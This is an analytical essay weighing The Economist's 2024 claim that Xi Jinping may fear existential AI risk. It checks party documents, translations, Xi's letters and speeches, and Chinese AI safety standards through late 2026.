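# "Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?": The Economist's 2024 claim and the evidence for it

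## What The Economist argued in August 2024

In late August 2024, The Economist, a British weekly, published "Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?", an article about whether China's leader has come to share the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity as a whole. The Economist argued that Xi takes such fears seriously, but did not call him a doomer. Its evidence was a series of signals from 2023 and 2024. The strongest were one clause in a Communist Party policy document and an official guide that explains the document to party members.

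Xi is general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, president of China and chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. The party post matters most, because the party sets policy and the government carries it out. The party's Central Committee, which has about two hundred full members, meets in full session once or twice a year. At its July 2024 session, known as the Third Plenum, it adopted the Decision, the policy document on which the article relies. The party's top bodies meet behind closed doors, so outsiders have to infer what Xi thinks from texts, letters and the standing of the people who advise him.

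The Economist used labels from the American debate to sort participants in China's AI debate into two camps. "Doomers" believe that AI, left unchecked, poses an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically worsen humanity's prospects. They tend to want stricter rules. "Accelerationists" stress the benefits of AI and want faster development with lighter rules. The article was partly a reply to Western accelerationists who assume that accelerationists face no opposition in China. The headline concerns only Xi's beliefs, which are separate from what the Chinese state does about AI. Neither his beliefs nor the state's actions settle whether China would slow down.

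### The case in the article

The article opens with Henry Kissinger's visit to Beijing in July 2023, a few months before his death, when the former American secretary of state warned Xi about catastrophic risks from AI. American technology executives and former officials later met informally with Chinese counterparts, partly to discuss the same subject. The visit is good evidence that Xi has heard the warning, but not of how he took it.

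Until then, Chinese regulators had worried mainly about chatbots making politically unacceptable statements about the Communist Party. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, supports this. Under rules of July 2023, developers must register public chatbots and image generators with the authorities, who test the models before release. Developers had registered 302 such systems by the end of 2024. The tests cover political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, but barely address the possibility that a model might escape human control.

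According to The Economist, the accelerationists wanted to keep it that way. Zhu Songchun, a party adviser, runs a state-backed programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities in all areas. He ranked the development of AI alongside the Mao-era programme that gave China its nuclear weapons and first satellite. Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology, used an old party slogan that development is the greatest security. In the same essay, however, he called for equal emphasis on development and governance and referred favourably to Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, while warning that bad governance could suppress innovation.

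A wider group of economic advisers backs such officials. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, describes these advisers as accelerationists who see AI as a cure for China's economic problems. It also found sceptics among the Chinese elite who complain of wasted resources and worry about jobs. These sceptics fit neither of The Economist's camps, since a person can doubt that AI is worth the money without fearing that it will end humanity.

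The Economist contrasted the accelerationists with a group of senior scientists who have access to the party. The most eminent is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In July 2024 Yao said that AI posed a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, and Xue Lan, who chairs a state expert committee on AI governance, also think AI may threaten the human race. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences expects AGI will one day regard people as people regard ants.

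The government was also divided. The industry ministry had drawn attention to safety and told researchers to test models for threats to humans. The science ministry and the state's economic planners favoured moving quickly, and most security officials seemed to regard falling behind America as the greater danger. According to The Economist, this dispute was why the government quietly dropped a national AI law, due in 2024, from its agenda.

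The public record supports the claim that the law was delayed better than the explanation that ministries were quarrelling. In May 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, still listed the law as "under preparation", according to Concordia AI, and in July an official of the legislature signalled that lawmakers would move in small steps. Kwan Yee Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, a talk on Concordia AI's research, reported that the official preferred using existing rules flexibly and running local trials. Legislators might well choose that course in a fast-moving field even if ministries agreed. A quarrel is still plausible, because Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, also describes several parts of the Chinese state competing to lead on AI governance.

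The Economist reasoned that Xi would make the decision because the ministries disagreed, and it offered three clues to his thinking. In June 2024 he wrote a letter to Yao, which the newspaper read as praise for Yao's work on AI. In July the Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety and listed it alongside dangers such as biological hazards and natural disasters. The study guide to the Decision then told party members not to sacrifice safety for growth. The Economist treated the plenum as Xi's clearest signal so far.

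Specialists read the plenum similarly. Ng called it one of the strongest public signals that the top of the Chinese system is concerned about AI safety. The China Media Project (2024), which studies the party's language, concluded that the subject had moved rapidly up the party's agenda. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, described China's highest leaders as increasingly wary of catastrophic risks, and pointed to calls by Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi for measures against loss of human control. All three described the leadership as a group, while The Economist attributed the concern to Xi personally. That attribution is reasonable, since the Central Committee is unlikely to adopt a text that Xi opposes, but his consent to one clause in a very long document is weak evidence of how strongly he holds the view.

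The newspaper hedged more than its headline suggests. It reported only at second hand that Xi had edited the study guide himself. It said the plenum document "may" lead to new restrictions on AI research, and that China would go further than any other big country if it restricted the most advanced work. Its firmest forecast, credited to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, was that China would probably create an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, as Britain and the United States had done in 2023. Sheehan was more guarded in his own article, dated 27 August 2024. He wrote that the government had announced nothing but was rumoured to be seriously considering the idea, and that rival agencies would first have to agree.

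ExoBrain (2024), a company newsletter of 30 August, dropped some of this caution when it said that Xi had reportedly expressed concerns about AI risks at the party gathering. The Economist had drawn an inference from a document and had not reported any remark by Xi in the meeting.

### How far the scientists' warnings reach

The scientists matter to the argument because academics tend to staff the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them as they develop policy. In the United States, Sheehan observes, technology executives often dominate the debate about AI. Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate. An academic's warning can therefore have more influence in China than in the United States.

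Xue Lan's committee shows how experts' ideas reach Xi. In September 2021 the committee, which advises the science ministry, issued ethical norms, one of which was that AI should always remain under human control. In October 2023 Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international rules, which contained almost the same words. That month Xue and Yao co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, warning that unchecked progress could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

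An idea from the scientists' committees did reach a text that Xi put forward, but it is harder to tell whether the fear behind the idea also reached him. Party leaders had said for years that AI must be "controllable", and Sheehan judges from the context that they meant national security and state control of the technology. China may also have had a diplomatic motive. A few weeks after Xi's initiative, it signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI at the British summit. Chinese officials have repeatedly worried about being excluded from international rule-making, and signing kept them involved whether or not they shared the declaration's concerns.

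Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and the head of a large AI laboratory, was as of August 2024 the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so top leaders. He also co-wrote a 2021 paper on AGI, which argued that a system able to improve itself repeatedly would bring catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. But the Politburo session took place in 2018, three years before the paper, so it is weak evidence of a link between the doomers and Xi. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. He was less alarmed than Yao, who argued at the same conference for an urgent shift of research towards safety.

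Public statements by Chinese experts also need careful reading. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three other prominent researchers, shrewd figures generally avoid contradicting party guidelines, and some repeat messages that officials have given them. Where the leadership has not settled on a view, experts have considerable room to say what they think. Most of the statements in the essay come from Chinese-language events and platforms with no foreign audience, so they are less likely to have been made for the benefit of outsiders. On this reading, the open talk of extinction in 2023 and 2024 is probably sincere, and it suggests that the party was still undecided rather than persuaded by the scientists.

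Not all the scientists who see grave danger want to slow AI development. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but later said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. Neither man fits obviously into either of The Economist's two camps. If Xi came to share their fears, he could also share their remedies, which are compatible with very fast development.

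The larger problem with inferring Xi's views from Yao's access is that advisers who favor speed have access too. Zhu Songchun also advises the party, and he urges it to move quickly on AI. Xi likely knows the argument for existential risk because he hears from Yao, but he likely knows the argument for speed as well. Sheehan, who takes the change in Chinese thinking seriously, still concluded that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about AI safety. The balance between these concerns also shifts, and The Economist assessed it at one point in time. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces a cycle between control and growth since 2017 that follows China's view of its own technological and economic position.

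### Xi's letter to Andrew Yao

Xi's letter to Yao of June 2024 is the only one of the article's clues that connects Xi personally with a scientist who fears for humanity's survival. It is also the easiest to check, because Chinese newspapers printed it in full. The text in the Shanghai daily Wenhui Bao (文汇报, 2024) is dated 11 June and has two short paragraphs and a closing wish for good health. Xi thanks Yao for twenty years of teaching and research at Tsinghua since his return from America, and praises him for turning love of country into service. He hopes that Yao will find new ways to train talent, promote interdisciplinary and frontier research, and help China become self-reliant in science and technology.

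The letter does not mention AI, safety or risk, so The Economist's description of it as praise for Yao's work on AI is based on Yao's reputation rather than Xi's words. Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024), the official English account, mentions AI only in Yao's job title, dean of Tsinghua's College of AI. Xi was replying to a letter from Yao, which Xinhua says was about training talent, scientific innovation and Yao's wish to contribute to the nation's rejuvenation. If Yao also raised the dangers of AI, Xinhua did not report it.

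A personal reply from Xi is still an honour, and Yao received his eight months after putting his name to a warning about human extinction. His public alarm had evidently not lost him Xi's favour. Because the letter was about patriotism and teaching, it supports only this modest conclusion.

Nine days later, Xi sent a letter about AI to the World Intelligence Expo, an industry fair. According to the official summary, *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulatory Letter to World Intelligence Expo 2024* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), he first calls AI "an important driving force" of a new scientific and industrial revolution, then discusses China's efforts to integrate AI into the real economy.

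## What the party's documents say

The Decision is better evidence of Xi's thinking than his letters are, because he led the group that drafted it. *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*, his speech to the Third Plenum, lists him as head of the group and Wang Huning, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang as his deputies. All three sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body. The group worked for about seven months, considered 1,911 comments and made 221 changes to its draft. AI safety takes up half of one sentence in the finished document, which has 60 subsections on subjects from farmland to the armed forces.

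The official English translation calls the document a "Resolution". That word usually translates a different Chinese term, according to *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* by NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature.

### The clause in Chinese and English

The clause reads 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The words mean establish (建立), artificial intelligence (人工智能), safety or security (安全, anquan), supervision or regulation (监管) and system (制度). In the official English text of the CPC Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), the party promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

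The literal version is a little stronger. The word translated as "oversight", 监管, is the same one the Decision uses for the regulation of finance, where the official translators wrote "regulatory". The clause therefore probably calls for rules, and not only the "monitoring" that The Economist described. It does not call for a law, assign any ministry to supervise AI or set a test that models must pass. NPC Observer counts seven laws that the Decision expressly tells the legislature to pass or amend by 2029, including a finance law and an environmental code, and none of them is about AI.

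Anquan is harder to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually means preventing AI systems from causing harm, while AI security suggests protecting them from attackers or protecting the state. On the day the Decision was published, Bloomberg's summary used the phrase "AI security supervision system" for what China would set up. Someone who read only that summary would have had little reason to think of AI escaping human control.

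Concordia AI pointed out that the official English translation has "safety" in this clause, although translations of some earlier Chinese documents had "security". The choice is notable because the party's own translators made it and used the same wording in the English version of Xi's speech. But it is weak evidence, because Chinese officials carry out the Chinese text. In the first half of the same sentence, where the party promises a stronger "cybersecurity system", the translators rendered the same word, anquan, as "security". One sentence earlier, they used both words for biology, "biosafety and biosecurity".

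Independent translators have the same trouble. Interpret: China, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published part of the study guide in English as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. Its translator wrote "AI safety" in the heading of the question about this clause, "AI security" in the first line of the answer, and later "AI Security Summit" for Britain's AI Safety Summit. The English wording cannot show which danger the party had in mind, so analysts have looked at the surrounding text.

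### Where AI appears in the Decision

*Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, a commentary by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, identifies four mentions of AI in the Decision. One is in a list of strategic industries the party wants to promote, alongside aerospace, biomedicine and quantum technology. Another, about online content, calls for better ways of "developing and managing" generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images). A third lists AI among the subjects for cooperation with foreign countries, along with energy, taxation and disaster mitigation. Only the fourth, the safety clause, treats AI as a danger to the public.

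Sheehan's argument is based on where the safety clause appears, which is in the national security section, in a subsection on "public security governance". That subsection first covers the response to major emergencies and disaster prevention and relief, then workplace accidents, the safety of food and medicines, early warning of biological dangers, cybersecurity and finally AI. Sheehan infers from this grouping that the drafters were thinking of large-scale threats to the public, "akin to natural and industrial disasters or public health threats".

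He is confident that the clause is not about what chatbots say, because the Decision deals with generative AI elsewhere. *WSJ, Odd Lots Podcast, Third Plenum on GenAI*, a short analysis by the technology newsletter Interconnected, locates that passage in the section on culture, in a subsection about managing the internet, guiding public opinion online and protecting minors. It concludes that the government regards generative AI as a risk to be managed, since nobody can guarantee in advance what a chatbot will say. Because the culture section covers the party's older worry about politically unacceptable output, the safety clause is probably about something else.

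This argument makes it likely that the Central Committee saw AI as a possible source of serious harm to many people. It does not show that the committee was thinking of human extinction or loss of control. The subsection mentions neither, and its list also includes tainted food and unsafe factories, which do not threaten humanity's survival. The sentence on AI also covers cybersecurity, so the drafters may have been worried about attacks on AI systems or attacks that people carry out with them.

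The Economist called the clause a reference to AI's "potential to endanger humans". That is fair if it means that AI could hurt people, as a bad medicine can, but readers of an article about doomers are likely to think it means a threat to humanity's survival. Chinese officials were able to write about that fear directly. A standards committee discussed AI becoming uncontrollable in a safety framework issued in September 2024, but the Central Committee had not done so in July.

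When Xi summarised the national security measures for the Central Committee in his speech to the plenum, he mentioned only two items from the subsection on public security: the response to major emergencies and the oversight of AI safety. He left out food, medicines, workplace accidents, biological dangers and cybersecurity. The Economist did not use this detail. A likely reason for Xi's choice is that the AI measure was new. The subsection calls for improving, refining or strengthening the other systems it covers, and for "instituting" only this one. Xi also spoke on behalf of the Politburo and did not explain what the danger was. Even so, the speech is more direct evidence than the letter to Yao that Xi thought AI safety worth raising with the party's leaders.

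### The study guide and its authors

The Economist's other main source was the study guide, which it said Xi "is said to have personally edited". The party published more than one guide. Xinhua's *CPC plenum documents, study guides released* (2024) reported that five books about the plenum were launched on 24 July, three days after the Decision came out. One guide, translated in part as CSIS Interpret: China's *Guidebook on the Resolution of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) Central Committee*, is a collection of essays by state councillors and ministers. The Economist used a different one, the book of 100 questions and answers. The newspaper's quotations match the answer to question 97, on why China needs a regulatory system for AI safety, almost phrase by phrase.

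The claim about Xi's editing is harder to check. CSIS Interpret: China describes the book as the joint work of teams at two party publishing houses, one belonging to the Propaganda Department and the other to the Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. According to Ng, Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee co-edited the study materials. Both accounts can be true, since leaders may review or formally approve a text that staff have written.

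Someone may also have confused the guide with the Decision. Xi and three Standing Committee colleagues led the drafting of the Decision, and Ng said something similar about the study materials. This is a guess, and the evidence neither confirms nor rules out that Xi edited the guide. The answer to question 97 refers to Xi in the third person and praises the "great importance" he attaches to balancing AI's development with its safety, so it reads like staff work. It is best treated as the party's authorised explanation of the clause, not necessarily in Xi's own words.

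### Question 97 beside The Economist's quotations

Each difference between the newspaper's version and the Chinese text is small, but most make the guide sound more alarmed about AI than it is.

| The Economist's version | Chinese text | Closer rendering |
|---|---|---|
| "uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety" | 以牺牲安全为代价的粗放增长 | crude, input-driven growth at the expense of safety |
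| AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" | 人工智能攸关全人类命运 | AI bears on the fate of all mankind |
| AI must always be controllable | 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 | ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable |
| Regulation should be pre-emptive rather than reactive | 前瞻预防; 边发展、边治理 | forward-looking prevention; govern while developing |

"Uninhibited growth" is a translation of 粗放增长 (cufang zengzhang), an economics term usually translated as "extensive growth". It means growth that comes from adding more labour, capital and raw materials instead of using them better, though the English phrase suggests developers racing ahead without restraint. The party contrasts such growth with "high-quality development", its name for growth based on technology and efficiency. The sentence in question 97 is in a paragraph arguing that China needs AI regulation to achieve high-quality development.

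The Economist was right that the guide tells officials not to sacrifice safety for growth. The sentence does concern AI, since the whole answer is about AI and the same paragraph warns of "unpredictable" risks from a disruptive technology. But the guide is criticising a wasteful kind of economic growth, and it does not ask anyone to slow down AI research.

The verb in the second row matters more. 攸关 (youguan) means that something bears closely on a matter of importance. Saying that AI bears on the fate of mankind means that the stakes are high, for good or ill, while saying that it "will determine" that fate is a rather ominous prediction. The Chinese phrase is still strong language for an official text, but it comes at the start of a paragraph about diplomacy, and "common destiny" for humanity is a standard slogan of Chinese foreign policy.

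The Economist joined the two phrases with "since", which made mankind's fate the reason AI had to be controllable. The compilers did not make that connection. After the phrase about mankind's fate, they wrote that all countries attach importance to regulating AI, citing the United States, the European Union and Britain. The demand for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI appears in earlier paragraphs, and it is the old party formula that Sheehan had linked to national security and state control of the technology.

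The Economist was closer to the text on pre-emptive regulation. The text rejects "development first, governance later" and calls for doing both at the same time. It also asks regulators to look for the weak points of each disruptive innovation. A regulator could follow these instructions without holding back any model.

The risks listed in the answer show what the compilers feared better than any single phrase does. They wrote that AI may change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, infringe on privacy and challenge the norms of international relations, and that it would affect government, economic security, social stability and global governance. They did not mention extinction, AI-designed weapons, systems that escape human control or the superhuman systems that worry Yao and Zeng. They used 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI, but applied it to the large models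 and generative AI that already existed.

The document also praised AI, calling it an "important engine" of high-quality development and comparing it to the lead goose in a flying formation, which pulls the rest along. One of the three reasons it gave for regulating AI was the speed of the technology's development and the resulting risks. The others were economic growth and China's wish to help lead the global governance of AI. Under the last heading, it objected to "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), an American phrase for tight controls on selected technologies, and called for countries to share more technology.

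### How Sheehan's reading changed

Sheehan became more cautious about the clause as the party's explanations appeared. At first, in a comment quoted by Bit Wise, he called it the clearest indication yet that concern about AI safety had reached the top leadership and that the leaders intended to act on it. "Big deal, imho," he wrote. By 27 August he had compared the Decision with the commentaries on it and found "a mixed picture". He still thought that the party saw AI safety in terms of large-scale threats to the public and planned to address them, but he considered it unclear which threats it meant and what it would do.

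He was cautious partly because the risks named in the study guide were not the extreme ones that Western researchers discuss under the heading of AI safety. By contrast, an opinion article in the People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, stressed the potential dangers of large models, according to Sheehan. It called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for advanced techniques to ensure the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models".

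This is closer to the scientists' concerns than anything in the Decision or question 97, because it treats control of the most capable models as a technical problem that researchers have yet to solve. But an opinion article carries much less authority than a Central Committee decision, and Sheehan does not say who wrote this one. Its publication shows that the party's main newspaper was willing to print such views a few weeks after the plenum, but not that the drafters of the clause held them.

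The head of China's internet regulator, Zhuang Rongwen, gave a more ordinary account of what the plenum meant for AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, Zhuang told Xinhua on 12 August that China would develop standards for safety testing and emergency response. He wanted to prevent fake information, intellectual property violations and leaks of personal information. Zhuang was discussing the Decision's plans for the internet, so he may have been thinking more of the passage on generative AI than of the safety clause. But his agency already vetted chatbots before their release and was an obvious candidate to carry out any new rules. In the same interview he promised stronger Chinese models and more computing power.

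## What Xi said and the state did afterwards

Xi spoke about AI several more times in the two years after the plenum, and his remarks about risk became more specific. In July 2026 he publicly raised the danger of losing control of AI, which neither the Decision nor question 97 of the study guide mentions. Chinese regulators changed their approach less and mostly wrote rules about harms that AI products already cause, such as banned content and leaked data.

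### Xi's statements in 2025 and 2026

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. At these sessions an outside expert lectures the leaders, Xi gives a speech, and the state news agency publishes a summary. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, Xi said that AI brought both "unprecedented development opportunities" and "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for faster work on laws and ethical guidelines, and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Chinese government had never before described AI's risks as unprecedented. The summary had a whole paragraph on AI safety, compared with half a sentence in the Decision.

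Xi also said a good deal about development. He wanted China to become self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software, and he promised tax incentives, government purchasing and help with financing. In *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society took this passage as a response to American technology controls and to what the leadership probably saw as "an existential threat from falling behind on AI development". Triolo was describing a threat from the United States, which China would counter by developing more AI.

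Other contributors disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the remark about risks Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how closely the message matched earlier ones. The summary did not mention large language models or AGI, and the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a specialist in computer vision. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out that Xi had named no technology or scenario, though they thought the leaders might have discussed frontier AI. These omissions are weak evidence, because an official summary leaves out most of what people say in the room, but the published words could refer to job losses or fraud as easily as to human extinction.

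Xi raised loss of control (失控, shikong) at another study session, on 30 January 2026. The session was about China's "future industries", according to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), a translation of the official summary. Analysts disagree about what he meant. The Economist's *Why China’s government worries about AI* (April 2026) reported that Xi had mentioned, "perhaps for the first time", a possible loss of control over frontier AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a think tank in Berlin, wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that he had been discussing future technologies in general. Her reading fits the session's subject better, but AI Safety in China reported that Chinese state media later connected the phrase with AI, which may explain the difference.

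On 8 July 2026 Xi told a meeting of the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interpreted this as a shift from saying that AI might go wrong to saying that it is going wrong, in a speech that was otherwise upbeat. That is a lot to infer from one metaphor. The government had already described emerging technologies, including AI, as double-edged in a national security white paper of May 2025, so only the words "increasingly apparent" were new.

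Nine days later Xi appeared in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time and gave the keynote. He told his audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). Arcesati identifies this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Xi also asked countries to ensure that AI is "always under human control", which is close to the wording of his 2023 initiative.

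The Chinese sentence, which ends 防范失控的措施越要及时完善, is a little stronger than the English one. A closer translation would be that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control. Xi therefore treated the speed of progress as a reason for more safeguards, but did not suggest slowing it. Earlier in the speech he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

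Elsewhere, the official English translation makes Xi sound more cautious than the Chinese does. The English reads that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", while the Chinese gives equal weight to development and anquan, which covers both safety and security (发展和安全并重). This is a standard party formula.

Four months later, Xi returned to the subject of growth in *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific* (2026), his speech to business leaders in Shenzhen on 18 November. In a passage on innovation, he welcomed the spread of large AI models without mentioning their risks. He was inviting foreign companies to invest in China, so the speech is poor evidence that his concern had faded, but it does show that he readily discusses AI without raising that concern.

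### How specialists read the keynote

Arcesati found it unclear from the keynote whether China's leaders fear alignment failures, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. "Control" is as ambiguous here as "controllable" was in older party texts. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险) suggests a technical worry, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself. But the day before, the party's main theory journal had published an essay that took a wider view of human control. It was concerned that people should keep their judgment and power in an age of AI, which is different from stopping a rogue system.

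In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought the change in posture was subtle but real. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in passing. Lu argued that when Chinese models were well behind American ones, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that the gap has narrowed, they have more reason to show foreign audiences that they share international concerns, especially in countries where Chinese companies want customers. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic, and whether action would follow. Her account fits the cycle between control and growth that Singer and Sheehan traced.

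A wish to impress foreigners cannot be the whole explanation, because Xi had also raised the dangers of AI with the Politburo and with Chinese scientists. A narrowing gap could also make the fear more sincere, since a government has more reason to worry about powerful models when its own companies are about to build them.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected the speech to lead to tighter regulation, probably more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. She also noted that Xi had repeated China's support for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. That support is the best evidence in the speech against calling Xi a doomer. Neither a company nor the state can take back a published model, so a leader who expected such models to escape human control soon would have a strong reason to stop their release.

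In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast recorded within days of the keynote, Aqib Zakaria explained how Xi could want AI to be both open and safe. He said Chinese leaders think of AI as a normal technology, rather like the internet, that a country should spread as widely as possible while maintaining good cybersecurity. The host, Jordan Schneider, warned against taking the promises of openness at face value. He recalled that Xi's celebrated defence of open trade at Davos in 2017 came only weeks before China began putting economic pressure on South Korea.

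### What the state's rules cover

In the months after the plenum, Chinese officials came closest to the scientists' fears in the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024. The framework, written by a national standards committee known as TC260, lists many risks and ends with the possibility that AI might compete with humans for control. The second edition, a year later, warned that people could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that terrorists might obtain it through AI. "Loss of control" in that warning means the spread of weapons knowledge, not a machine escaping its makers.

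The committee's third edition followed in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the risks of combining AI with biology. Interest in extreme risks has therefore lasted and probably grown. But the frameworks are guidance that companies do not have to follow.

Officials left the same risks out of the standards that matter most to companies. In April 2025 the government finalised three national standards on the security of generative AI. The standards are formally recommendations, but developers comply in practice because they have to submit supporting documents when they register a product. The main standard covers 31 risks, including discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of "core socialist values". An early technical document for it had also referred to deception, self-replication and the ability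 to create malware or biological and chemical weapons. According to AI Safety in China, the drafters removed that reference and never restored it. The final standard does not require companies to test for these abilities, possibly because the drafters thought nobody could yet do so reliably.

The response to Xi's April 2025 speech was similar. Xi had asked for emergency response systems, and five months later TC260 published guidelines on AI emergencies. They divide incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and grade them on four levels of severity. After an incident, a company might have to suspend a service or retrain a model. Officials had carried out Xi's instruction for the risks they already knew how to handle, but AI Safety in China observed that the guidelines refer only briefly to attacks that use AI and do not mention loss of control.

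In October 2025 China's legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law and added an article on AI. Under the article, the state will support research, data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines and monitor risks more closely. The article creates no new duties for developers.

Researchers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, have explained why loss of control gets so little regulatory attention. They rated AGI-related loss of control a "medium-low priority", below data leaks from chatbots in certain industries. They accepted that the harm could be very severe but thought it unlikely in the near term because the technology was immature. They still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation, according to AI Safety in China. Someone with this view can agree with Andrew Yao about how bad the worst outcome would be and still see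 no need for rules now. The ranking would have to change if the researchers expected AGI sooner.

New standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could turn concern about losing control of AI into practical rules. A 2026 report on agent security mostly concerns data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. But AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* also found proposals to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene. These measures would help against a runaway system, whatever the motive for them. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports the total as of August 2026, but the number of standards alone is little evidence of concern about losing control.

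Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) concluded after the Shanghai conference that Chinese authorities were still concerned mainly with information security and politically sensitive content. It predicted that proposals about loss of control would get little support and that those about malicious use of AI had better prospects. The regulator's later warning, in September, weakens that judgment somewhat, though issuing a warning is much easier than issuing a rule.

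### The Economist's return to the subject

The Economist's article of April 2026 began with an AI agent called OpenClaw. In March, hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have it installed. Some users then lost sensitive data, and others ran up large computing bills without noticing. Regulators banned the software in banks and other sensitive sectors, and the government told a group of experts to propose safety standards for agents. The Chinese authorities have rarely tried to slow the spread of an AI product, and in this case they did so because of hacking and data leaks.

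The newspaper gave less weight to existential risk than it had in 2024. It wrote that China had until recently given "only glancing attention" to fears of a robot takeover, and devoted much of its space to employment. The share of Chinese workers who worry that AI might replace them rose from 49% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to a report by a state think tank. Taxi drivers in Wuhan had petitioned the government to slow the introduction of driverless cabs. Matt Sheehan told the newspaper it was hard to know whether the elite feared the technology itself or the public's growing anxiety about it.

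Xi's views are hard to infer from his speeches, because a party leader who worried only about unemployment and unrest would also speak of unprecedented risks and want early warning systems. An unnamed government adviser in Beijing told The Economist that the party, if forced to choose, would put its technological goals above everything else, because winning the AI race was a matter of "life or death". One anonymous adviser cannot speak for Xi, but the remark is consistent with what Triolo had inferred from the Politburo session a year earlier.

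### The 2024 forecasts as of late 2026

The forecast that China would probably create an AI safety institute was partly right. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's equivalent of the British and American institutes. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, with no known power to make companies submit models for testing. The internet regulator remains responsible for mandatory testing.

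The association may matter more as a channel for advice. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the association gave prominence to experts who seemed genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, and that Xi's recent speech suggested they might be influencing the leadership. The timing fits, but one cannot tell from Xi's words where they came from. Beijing also has an AI safety institute, led by Zeng Yi, the scientist who compared people's future place to that of ants. According to The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026), he and Xue Lan called in April 2026 for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it. Neither the association nor the institute yet tests the most advanced models for the state.

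The Economist had also suggested that the plenum document might lead to new restrictions on AI research. By late 2026 there was no sign of such restrictions. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, including the lead drafters of two unofficial model laws, wrote that China's rules apply to companies that offer AI services and exempt scientific research and open-source models. But they recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models.

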